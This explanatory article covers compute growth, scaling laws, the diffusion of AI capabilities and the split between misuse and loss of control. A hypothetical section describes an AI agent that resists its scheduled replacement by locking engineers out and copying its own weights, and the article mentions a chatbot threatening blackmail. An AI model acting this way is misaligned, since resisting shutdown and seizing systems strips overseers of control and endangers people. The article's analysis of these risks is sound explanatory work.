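# Compute growth and the risk of powerful AI in the wrong hands, human or artificial

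## What does it mean for powerful AI to fall into the wrong hands?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do work that ordinarily requires human intelligence, such as translating a text, writing software or planning an experiment. Most of its progress since about 2012 has come from neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, and from the computing power ("compute") that developers use to train them. The compute used to train the leading systems has grown several-fold a year, and they have become more capable each year. This growth worries people because someone might use a very capable system to do great harm, and because the system might itself act in ways that its overseers did not intend and could not stop. The phrase "the wrong hands" can cover both cases, though it fits the second loosely, since the hands would be the AI's own.

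### How a model comes to exist

A model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. It contains layers of small processing units, and each connection between two units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one affects the other. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. At first they are more or less random and the outputs are nonsense. Chips then process the training data while an algorithm measures how far each output is from its target and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds, the weights hold whatever the model has learned about grammar, chemistry or computer code, and even its developers can work out only part of this by examining the numbers.

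*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of an AI model into stages. In pre-training, which uses the most compute, the developer feeds the model a very large amount of text, images or sound; a language model typically learns by predicting the next word. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model by training it further on chosen examples, rewarding outputs that human raters prefer or that a computer can check, and teaching it to refuse certain requests. These refusals are stored in the model's weights, like everything else it has learned, so further training can remove them.

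The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce it. If a developer runs 20,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and each chip completes 10^15 operations a second, the run uses about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or 17 followed by 25 zeros. The true figure would be lower because real chips stand idle part of the time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that the total depends on the model's design, its number of weights, how much data passes through it and how often the developer reuses that data.

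Running the finished model is called inference, and the operations this takes are inference compute. A single answer takes almost no compute compared with the training run, but a popular service gives billions of answers, and Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI compute already went into inference. Reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can solve harder problems when they use more inference compute. Developers can also turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser or a command line and having it pursue a goal over many steps with little human involvement. Agents increase the risk because they can carry out actions that a bare text generator could only describe.

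The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the product is a set of files that is inexpensive to copy. Whoever holds a copy can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating any of the training. Sastry and colleagues base much of their case for governing compute on the difference between chips and things that can be copied this way. A chip is a physical object that only one buyer can have at a time, and a government can count it or block its sale. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to control because they can be passed on without the original holder losing them.

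### Open and closed release

A model's developer decides who gets its weights. With a closed-weight model, the developer keeps the weights, and other people send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can log or filter those requests, close an account, or fix a fault for every user at once. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, anyone can download, run and modify the weights. People often call these models open source, though most of their developers publish neither the training data nor the training code, and some attach restrictive licences. In between, some companies keep the weights but let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the customer's own data.

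Open release has benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines and keep patient records on site, and a university that could never pay for a training run can study the model's internals or adapt it to a neglected language. But the developer permanently gives up control. A determined user can fine-tune away the refusals, and the developer can neither see what the model does afterwards nor recall it. Hosting sites can take the files down, which deters casual users but does not stop anyone who already has a copy.

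Theft of a closed model's weights has much the same effect as an open release, and may be worse. Closed models are on average more capable than open ones, and many frontier models (those at or near the highest capability reached at a given date) are closed. A developer that plans an open release can also test the model with that in mind and remove dangerous material from the training data beforehand, while a developer whose model is stolen has no such chance.

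### The gang, the minister and the machine

Heron is a hypothetical closed-weight model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in the software that runs electricity networks. Its developer built it so that grid companies could fix those flaws.

An extortion gang bribes a contractor for a copy of Heron's weights. The gang trains the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then has it write an attack that blacks out a region until the grid company pays.

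In another scenario, nobody steals or leaks Heron's weights. The interior minister of the developer's home country has lawful access to Heron to protect the power grid. Shortly before an election, the minister tells officials to use it to cut power to the districts where the opposition is strongest, and to pass the outages off as equipment failure. The developer's security team sees only authorised logins.

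Or suppose that everyone involved is honest. A grid company deploys Heron as an agent to keep the power supply uninterrupted, and its training happened to reward continuous operation by any means. When engineers schedule a shutdown to replace the model, Heron uses a software flaw to lock them out of the control room's systems and copies its own weights to other machines, even though nobody gave it the aim of keeping control of the grid.

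The three stories involve the same model with the same skill, but differ in who or what directs it. The gang and the minister are examples of misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. The locked-out engineers face a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its overseers' intentions and they cannot readily stop or correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control more narrowly, limiting it to cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it.

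The engineers' trouble stems from misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Misalignment is common and need not be dangerous on its own. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a philosophy professor that it could blackmail and ruin him. Nobody at Microsoft had intended this, and the chatbot did not carry out the threat. To cause a loss of control, a misaligned system would also need the ability to defeat oversight and a position that gives it the opportunity to do so. Heron, for example, could not have locked anyone out of a power station if it had been running on an isolated test machine.

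### Where the classification comes from

The division between misuse and loss of control is older than the current generation of models. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives a widely used version, which sorts the dangers by cause into four groups. Malicious use covers intentional harm. Rogue AIs are systems that pursue goals against human interests, so the danger comes from the technology itself. The other two groups are an AI race, in which competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems or cede decisions to them, and organisational risks, meaning accidents in the firms that build AI.

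The gang and the minister are both examples of malicious use, but Hendrycks and colleagues separate "bottom-up" misuse by individuals and small groups from "top-down" misuse by governments and corporations. The distinction matters because a measure that hampers one can help the other. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes nearly the same distinctions. Its list of five risks separates AI autonomy, misuse by small actors and misuse by large actors.

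Racing and organisational failure help to explain how a model reaches the wrong party, or why its faults go unnoticed, but they don't introduce a new party that could control it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one sequence in which competition leads a company to save money on information security, one of its models leaks, and a malicious person obtains it. In another, a hurried team mistakes an advance in general capability for an advance in safety, and the company releases a powerful system that it cannot control. In Heron's case, the contractor who took the bribe may have had access because the firm had cut back on vetting, and the faulty training reward may have gone uncorrected because a rival was about to launch.

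These categories overlap. A month after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 in 2023, an open-source project called ChaosGPT turned it into an agent with instructions to "destroy humanity". The agent compiled some research on nuclear weapons, sent some tweets and got no further. If it had been far more capable, the episode would have begun as misuse and ended as a loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues classify the deliberate release of such agents as malicious use, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats cases where people direct a system to undermine human control as part of loss of control. The report also describes a slower form, which it calls passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many important decisions that human control gradually weakens. The idea of "wrong hands" is not much help there, because nobody seizes control.

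### From chips to harm

The argument for worrying about compute in particular is that more compute produces more capable models, that capability then spreads from the few developers who reach it first to many other people, and that sooner or later a malicious person or a misaligned system will control enough of it to do great harm. Restricting access to the chips or the models could interrupt this process. Each step in the argument could be false even if the others are true.

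Support for the claim that compute yields capability comes mainly from scaling laws, regularities that researchers have found in many areas of AI. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues report in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that performance on the training objective, such as predicting the next word, improves predictably as training compute rises. But researchers can't tell from a better score on that objective which specific skills a model will gain, and those skills are what make it useful or dangerous. Some striking abilities also don't require a large training run. AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, surpassed human performance with fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of the compute used to train models like GPT-4. A specialised model with dangerous abilities could need just as little compute, and measures aimed at large training runs would miss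 it.

AI capabilities spread in several ways. Chips get cheaper, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given ability. Some developers publish their models' weights, and thieves may steal others. Developers can also use distillation, training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which can pass on some of a closed model's ability without access to its weights. Heim and colleagues argue that as long as extra compute keeps improving models, the most capable ones will probably still come from a small number of developers. How reassuring this is depends on whether causing harm requires the best model or only one that is good enough.

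The more holders a dangerous model has, the more likely an attack becomes, because one bad holder can be enough. If each holder independently has a chance p of using the model for an attack, the chance of at least one attack among n holders is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a thousand, that chance is about 1 per cent with ten holders and about 63 per cent with a thousand. Holders need not be malicious themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that if several research groups have a risky model and only one of them thinks publication worthwhile, that group decides for everybody. This reasoning applies to the gang, but not to the minister, who needed no spread of capability, or to a misaligned system, which could do its damage from the only copy in existence.

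To restrict access, governments can withhold chips or impose duties on developers whose models exceed a compute threshold, a set amount of training compute. Developers can guard their weights and practise staged access, giving a model first to selected users and then to others in steps. States can also agree to take some of these measures together. Any of these measures might have kept Heron from the gang, but most would have left the minister's access untouched, and some would have made it more valuable by ensuring that few others had anything comparable. Hendrycks and colleagues, who favour restricted access, warn that keeping AI in the hands of a trusted minority could lead to an entrenched totalitarian regime. They therefore want the most dangerous systems, if they exist at all, to be controlled by a democratically accountable body with strong checks on its power.

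## How fast is computing power growing, and what does it buy?

Restricting access to chips or large training runs can limit dangerous AI only if the dangerous abilities depend on a great deal of compute. For several years, compute and capability have risen together. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The largest models are now trained with about 10,000 times as much compute as in 2020.

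The supply of chips is growing more slowly. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5× a year since 2024, after rising roughly 6× in 2023 following the release of ChatGPT. Performance per dollar has risen about 49 per cent a year since 2023, but it hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending.

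Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million. A run that kept 20,000 H100s busy for 100 days would take Colossus 2 about 32 hours. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

Training runs have grown because developers use more chips at once, the chips are better, and the runs last longer. Epoch AI estimates that training time has risen about 1.4× a year since 2020. If better chips contribute 1.49×, the improvement in performance per dollar, then the value of the chips used in a run must have grown about 2.4× a year for training compute to grow about 5× (1.4 × 1.49 × 2.4 ≈ 5). This split is rough because the rates cover different periods, but it fits Epoch AI's separate estimate that training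 costs rise 3.5× a year. On a logarithmic scale, longer runs account for about a fifth of the growth under this split, compared with about a third in Epoch AI's own estimate, which goes back to 2018.

### Why fivefold growth cannot last

A developer that starts a training run is committed to the chips and methods available that day, so a rival that starts later with better ones can still finish with a stronger model. Using a simple model of this trade-off, Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. It expects frontier runs to reach that length around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute slows from 5× a year to about 3.6× unless developers add chips faster.

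Training runs cannot keep adding chips faster than the world's supply grows. If sales of new computing capacity grow 2.5× a year, the world's installed capacity eventually grows at about the same rate. A training run that grows 5× a year without getting longer would then have to double its share of that capacity each year. Starting from 1 per cent, it would need all of it in under seven years.

So far the leading developers have had room to expand. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. OpenAI had about 1.7 million and Anthropic probably more than 1 million. The five developers with the most compute (these two, xAI, and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta) probably had less than half of the world total. Much of the rest ran recommendation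 systems, smaller developers' models and other kinds of AI.

OpenAI's computing power grew around 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if two developers together started with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadrupled it every year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry that supplies them.

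Money then becomes the constraint. Capital spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of gross world product, and already consumed most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. To keep compute growing 4× a year once the headroom is gone, the industry would have to more than double that spending every year, even allowing for better chips. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI itself starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. At a growth rate of 3.5× a year, the cost of a single training run would rise from $500 million to $21 billion in three years.

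Construction time also limits how fast computing power can grow. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the consumption of a million American homes, takes about two years to build, so the capacity available in 2028 depends heavily on decisions companies are making now. None of these limits would stop progress. Even if spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, and developers can train new models on the compute they already have. But the 5× trend is a poor basis for forecasts much past the end of the decade.

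### Scaling laws

The best quantitative evidence that more compute makes models more capable comes from pre-training, which trains a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how developers score these predictions. They give the model the words "I really like" and look up the probability it assigned to the word that follows in the text, "chocolate". They take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, do the same for every other token in a body of text, and average the results to get the loss, also called log-perplexity. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

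In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights in the model, D is the number of tokens in its training data, and A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. A/N^α is the loss from having too few weights, and B/D^β is the loss from having too little data.

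Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND operations. For each token, each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and in about four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust the weights. With a fixed compute budget, a developer can therefore train a larger model only by using less data. As the budget grows, the loss is lowest when N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). Both reducible terms of the loss then shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

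Hoffmann and colleagues published α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which makes that last exponent about −0.154. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model about 2.8 times as large on about 3.5 times as much data. The reducible loss then falls by about 30 per cent, since 10^(−0.154) ≈ 0.70. Halving it takes about 90 times the compute, or nearly three years of growth at 5× a year.

The total loss falls much less. The formula gives a loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla, the group's main model, which had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Only 0.25 of that loss is reducible, and ten times the compute would bring the total down to about 1.86.

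Developers no longer follow this recipe closely. Patel and Han (2026) note in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that developers overtrain frontier models by a factor of up to 100 relative to the Chinchilla optimum. They accept less efficient training because a smaller model costs less to run.

### From lower loss to new abilities

A 0.08 drop in loss is weak evidence about specific skills because loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are routine. The same drop could come from slightly better predictions of punctuation and common phrases, or from much better predictions of the few tokens that a chemical argument depends on.

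Long tasks also magnify small changes in reliability. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time finishes less than 1 per cent of such tasks. At 99 per cent it finishes 37 per cent of them, and at 99.9 per cent it finishes 90 per cent. The error rate per step may have fallen smoothly, but the ability would seem to appear almost suddenly to anyone who tracked only completed tasks.

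Researchers have had some success predicting larger models' scores on a particular benchmark from those of smaller ones. This requires a benchmark for the ability and smaller models that show some trace of it. Both may be missing for dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which level of loss.

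### Compute after pre-training

Scaling laws like these describe only pre-training, but developers now also use large amounts of compute elsewhere, including in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems, a program or a rater scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Each attempt uses inference compute, so training on hard problems that need long attempts takes a lot of compute.

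Reinforcement learning can improve a model substantially. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pre-training losses were roughly the same. They scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (Epoch AI's own table has 129 and 147). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. GPT-5 fits a simple link between compute and capability even less well. It scores 150, against 138 for its predecessor GPT-4.5, but *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute, because OpenAI had concentrated on scaling up the post-training of a smaller model.

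A developer or user can also use more compute when running a finished model. Reasoning models may generate thousands of tokens of intermediate work, which lets them try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Several copies can also attempt the same problem in parallel. If a model solves a problem once in twenty tries, fifty independent attempts give a 92 per cent chance of at least one solution. Repeated attempts help most when a computer can pick out a correct one, as it can with a program that must pass a set of tests, and much less with a business plan, which is harder to check automatically.

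The hardware used to train a model can also run many agents on different tasks. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token. Training takes about 6N per token because it also includes a backward pass. If a model uses 100 billion weights per token, a data centre with 1.5 million H100-equivalents running at a tenth of peak speed could produce about 750 million tokens a second. That is enough for 7.5 million agents each writing 100 tokens a second, though memory, network and software limits would lower the number in practice. Still, whoever owns a cluster large enough to train a frontier model can run enormous numbers of copies once training ends, while a thief who takes only the weights lacks the hardware to do so.

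Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up around the time developers began to spend compute in these ways. According to Epoch AI, the highest score rose by 6 points a year among models without extended reasoning, and by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 162. The points are a statistical construct, so a rise from 130 to 140 does not necessarily mean the same gain in useful ability as a rise from 150 to 160.

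Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the speed-up was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to past results and checking how well each predicted later ones. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, a combined mathematics score, and the length of software task that models can complete half the time. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, then progress two to three times as fast as before. The fourth measure, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

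Epoch AI could not determine how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from extra inference compute, because both grew over the same few months. The measures that show acceleration are also weighted towards mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers easily and developers have put most of their effort. AI's skill at persuasion or laboratory work may have improved more slowly.

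The timing also varied by company. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist (2024) argued in November 2026 that the 2024 speed-up was specific to OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling of pace only in late 2025. If both companies went through the same one-time shift to large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic's later speed-up is weaker evidence that AI progress in general keeps accelerating.

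### Getting more from the same compute

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly pre-training methods improve. It found that better methods halved the compute needed to reach a set level of performance about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is an efficiency gain of about 2.8× a year. Epoch AI's calculations use a similar central figure of 3×, with a range from 2× to 6×.

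Other estimates go as high as about 60× a year, but they tend to measure something broader. Ho and colleagues compared how well models predict two fixed collections of text. The higher estimates measure how much less training compute a later model needs to match an earlier one's benchmark scores by any means, including better post-training and distillation from stronger models. A follower can improve very fast by these means, so its progress doesn't show that the leaders' own methods have improved as quickly. The compute needed for a given ability can therefore fall faster or slower than the most capable models improve.

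Estimates also depend on whether better data counts as progress in algorithms. Patel and Han trained small models with different combinations of the publicly known methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year, which is below the estimate from Ho and colleagues.

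The small scale of these experiments may explain the low figure. Each run used at most 10^19 FLOP, millions of times less than a frontier run, and some improvements are worthwhile only in large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a design change saves 10 per cent of the compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. Patel and Han add that much research on model design was meant to stop very large runs from breaking down, so that developers could use the extra chips at all, rather than to save compute. Better data, on the other hand, may help large models less, because they have enough capacity to absorb a good deal of poor material.

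Less wealthy developers can also make large efficiency gains. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how the company matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro using about 50 times fewer FLOP, for around $0.5 million. The comparison covers only pre-training and one open-weight model, so it does not establish a yearly rate. But it shows that two developers' methods can differ widely in efficiency at the same time, which is another reason estimates disagree.

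### The 2026 fall in pre-training loss

Outsiders could only guess how quickly the leading companies' pre-training was improving until late 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Loss was measured on text from OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. Pachocki argues that loss is a better guide to the overall course of AI than the many techniques developers build on top of a pre-trained model, and proposes it as a shared measure for safety standards.

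GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. The geometric average of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token rose from 37 per cent with GPT-3.5 to 40 per cent with GPT-4 and 47 per cent at a loss of 0.76. It would be 50 per cent at 0.69. These increases look small compared with what the models could do.

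*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, plots the loss figures against the models' release dates. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Steady growth in compute should instead make each year's drop smaller than the last. With the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues found, compute that grows 5× a year removes about 22 per cent of the remaining reducible loss annually.

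One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, points out that the company had reportedly failed to scale up pre-training for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In this explanation, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated and then scaled up several times on chips it already had. The fast decline would end once those accumulated gains were used up. The first part of this explanation fits Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, in which pre-training loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning.

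Some of the bend could also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which alters an average taken per token unless the company corrected for it. The test set was also small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

A third possibility is that pre-training research has become faster, partly because AI systems now help with it. Pachocki thinks a rapid succession of fundamental advances in pre-training could conceivably come as soon as 2027. OpenAI's chart doesn't show how much of the 2026 decline in loss came from faster research, because it plots loss against time rather than training FLOP, which Raschka complains about.

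Suppose that Hoffmann's exponents held for OpenAI's code, and that a developer wanted to lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 with compute alone. By a rough calculation, this would take about six times the compute if the irreducible part of the loss were 0.3, and more than seventy times if it were 0.6. OpenAI has published neither the irreducible loss nor the compute, so the curve could reflect either a moderate scale-up or a very large gain in efficiency.

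The broader measures of capability did not bend in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. A model with a better base might gain less from long reasoning than its loss would suggest. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time, and makes the related point that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training but leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds.

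### Is compute still the main driver?

Epoch AI's dashboard describes AI progress as "dominated by scale", but whether that holds depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, the combined effect is like a 15-fold annual increase in compute, and growth in compute accounts for about 59 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency improved 60× a year, compute's share would be 28 per cent. The 60× figure probably overstates efficiency gains at the frontier, because it includes what followers learn from leaders. But compute's share would fall below half if efficiency improved more than 5× a year, and 5× is within Epoch AI's own range.

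Compute and algorithms are also hard to separate. Researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better methods, and some of those methods help little without a very large cluster. Fewer chips would so slow algorithmic progress too, though no one has a good measure of how much. A developer's total compute, including what it uses for experiments, reinforcement learning and running finished models, is therefore a better guide to its position than the size of its largest training run. GPT-5 showed that a more capable model can come from a smaller training run, which makes training compute a less reliable stand-in for danger in any law that uses it that way.

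## How soon does a frontier capability become cheap and widely available?

Better chips and algorithms help both the developers at the frontier and everyone behind them. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) describe this with a simple model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. A developer invests i dollars in training, which buys b = f_h(i) operations, and those operations produce an AI model with performance p = f_a(b). Here f_h represents the price-performance of hardware and f_a the efficiency of algorithms. Both improve over time, so a given sum buys more performance each year.

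The improvement has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that each developer gets better performance from the same budget. Training a program to classify 93 per cent of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 by 2021. Almost anyone could afford that, but a company that spent $1,000 could train a better program.

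The biggest investors therefore usually reach a new ability first and stay ahead as it spreads. The model assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that all developers benefit equally from better methods, and that they use only models they have trained themselves. In reality, the leaders have raised their spending faster than others and keep some methods secret, which widens their lead, although followers can reduce it by copying finished models.

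A lead in performance matters less once further gains stop being useful. Programs could already read over 99 per cent of handwritten digits correctly in the early 2000s, so later improvements made little practical difference. Further gains may also stop being useful for some attacks. An intruder doesn't need the best model if a middling one can break into a hospital's unpatched server.

### What it costs to catch up

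If hardware performance per dollar improves 1.49× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3× a year, the central figures from Epoch AI, the cost of matching a given training run falls by a factor of 4.47 each year. After three years it has fallen by a factor of about 89, so another developer could match a $1 billion run for about $11 million.

The answer depends heavily on the algorithmic rate, which Epoch AI puts anywhere between 2× and 6× a year:

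| Algorithmic improvement | Cost after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× a year | $336 million | $113 million | $38 million |
| 3× a year | $224 million | $50 million | $11 million |
| 6× a year | $112 million | $13 million | $1.4 million |

The cost would fall below $1 million in a little over three years at the fastest of these rates, and in more than six years at the slowest. Cheaper hardware matters less than better algorithms. If chips stopped getting cheaper while algorithms improved 3× a year, the cost after three years would be only $37 million.

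These figures cover a single successful run. A follower also has to pay for researchers and experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. The leader also keeps scaling up. If its spending grew 3.5× a year, in line with the recent growth in training costs, its run in year three would cost $43 billion and use about 3,800 times the effective compute of the original.

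### Training and running

A follower who can obtain a finished model needs far less hardware than one who has to train it. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba used 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train one version of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model released in 2025. The model has 235 billion weights but uses only 22 billion of them for each token, so producing a token takes about 4.4 × 10^10 operations. The compute used for training would be enough to generate about 109 trillion tokens. An agent producing 100 tokens a second would take roughly 35,000 years to generate that many.

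The training run would have taken 1,000 chips about 56 days, even if each had sustained 10^15 operations a second. Running the model mainly requires enough memory to hold its weights. At one byte per weight, they take up 235 gigabytes, which fits on a single server with eight H100s that a small business can rent by the hour.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did something similar with GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026. According to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on their own cloud servers without sending any queries to Z.ai. A criminal could also download and run the model this way.

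Somewhat weaker models may not even need a server. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less (*Open-weight models*). Running thousands of agents at once still takes a lot of hardware or money, but that is getting easier too. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run agents was growing 4.6× in a year, compared with 2.6× for computing capacity (*Data Insights*).

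Customers can pay someone else to run a model for them. In July 2026, a million output tokens cost $50 with Anthropic's Fable and $15 with Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). The same number of tokens cost $4.40 with GLM-5.2 and $0.87 with DeepSeek V4.

### Copying without a new training run

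Developers behind the frontier have sometimes caught up much faster than falling compute requirements would suggest. Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 less than six months after GPT-5, and it scored 148 to GPT-5's 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute. At 3× a year, algorithmic progress alone would take more than two years to cut compute that much. The estimate of GPT-5's compute is speculative, and a developer can tune a model to do well on benchmarks, but Moonshot may also have benefited from others' earlier work.

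The most direct shortcut is to obtain the weights, from an open release or by theft. Distillation requires only access to a stronger model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a developer pays for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it.

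How much a student model learns from its teacher depends on the student's size and on the subject. In results that Epoch AI collected, DeepSeek's R1 scored 97.3 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 71.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. A student with 32 billion weights, trained on R1's outputs, scored 94.3 and 62.1 per cent. One with 1.5 billion weights scored 83.9 per cent in mathematics but only 33.8 per cent in science, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A small model may therefore acquire a narrow skill without the teacher's broad knowledge.

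Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so distillation alone would not make up the difference. Companies trying to catch up also need their own reinforcement learning to build reasoning skills that are reliable across many kinds of task.

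There is good evidence that Chinese developers have collected American models' outputs on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These numbers measure how much data the companies gathered, but not how much it improved their models.

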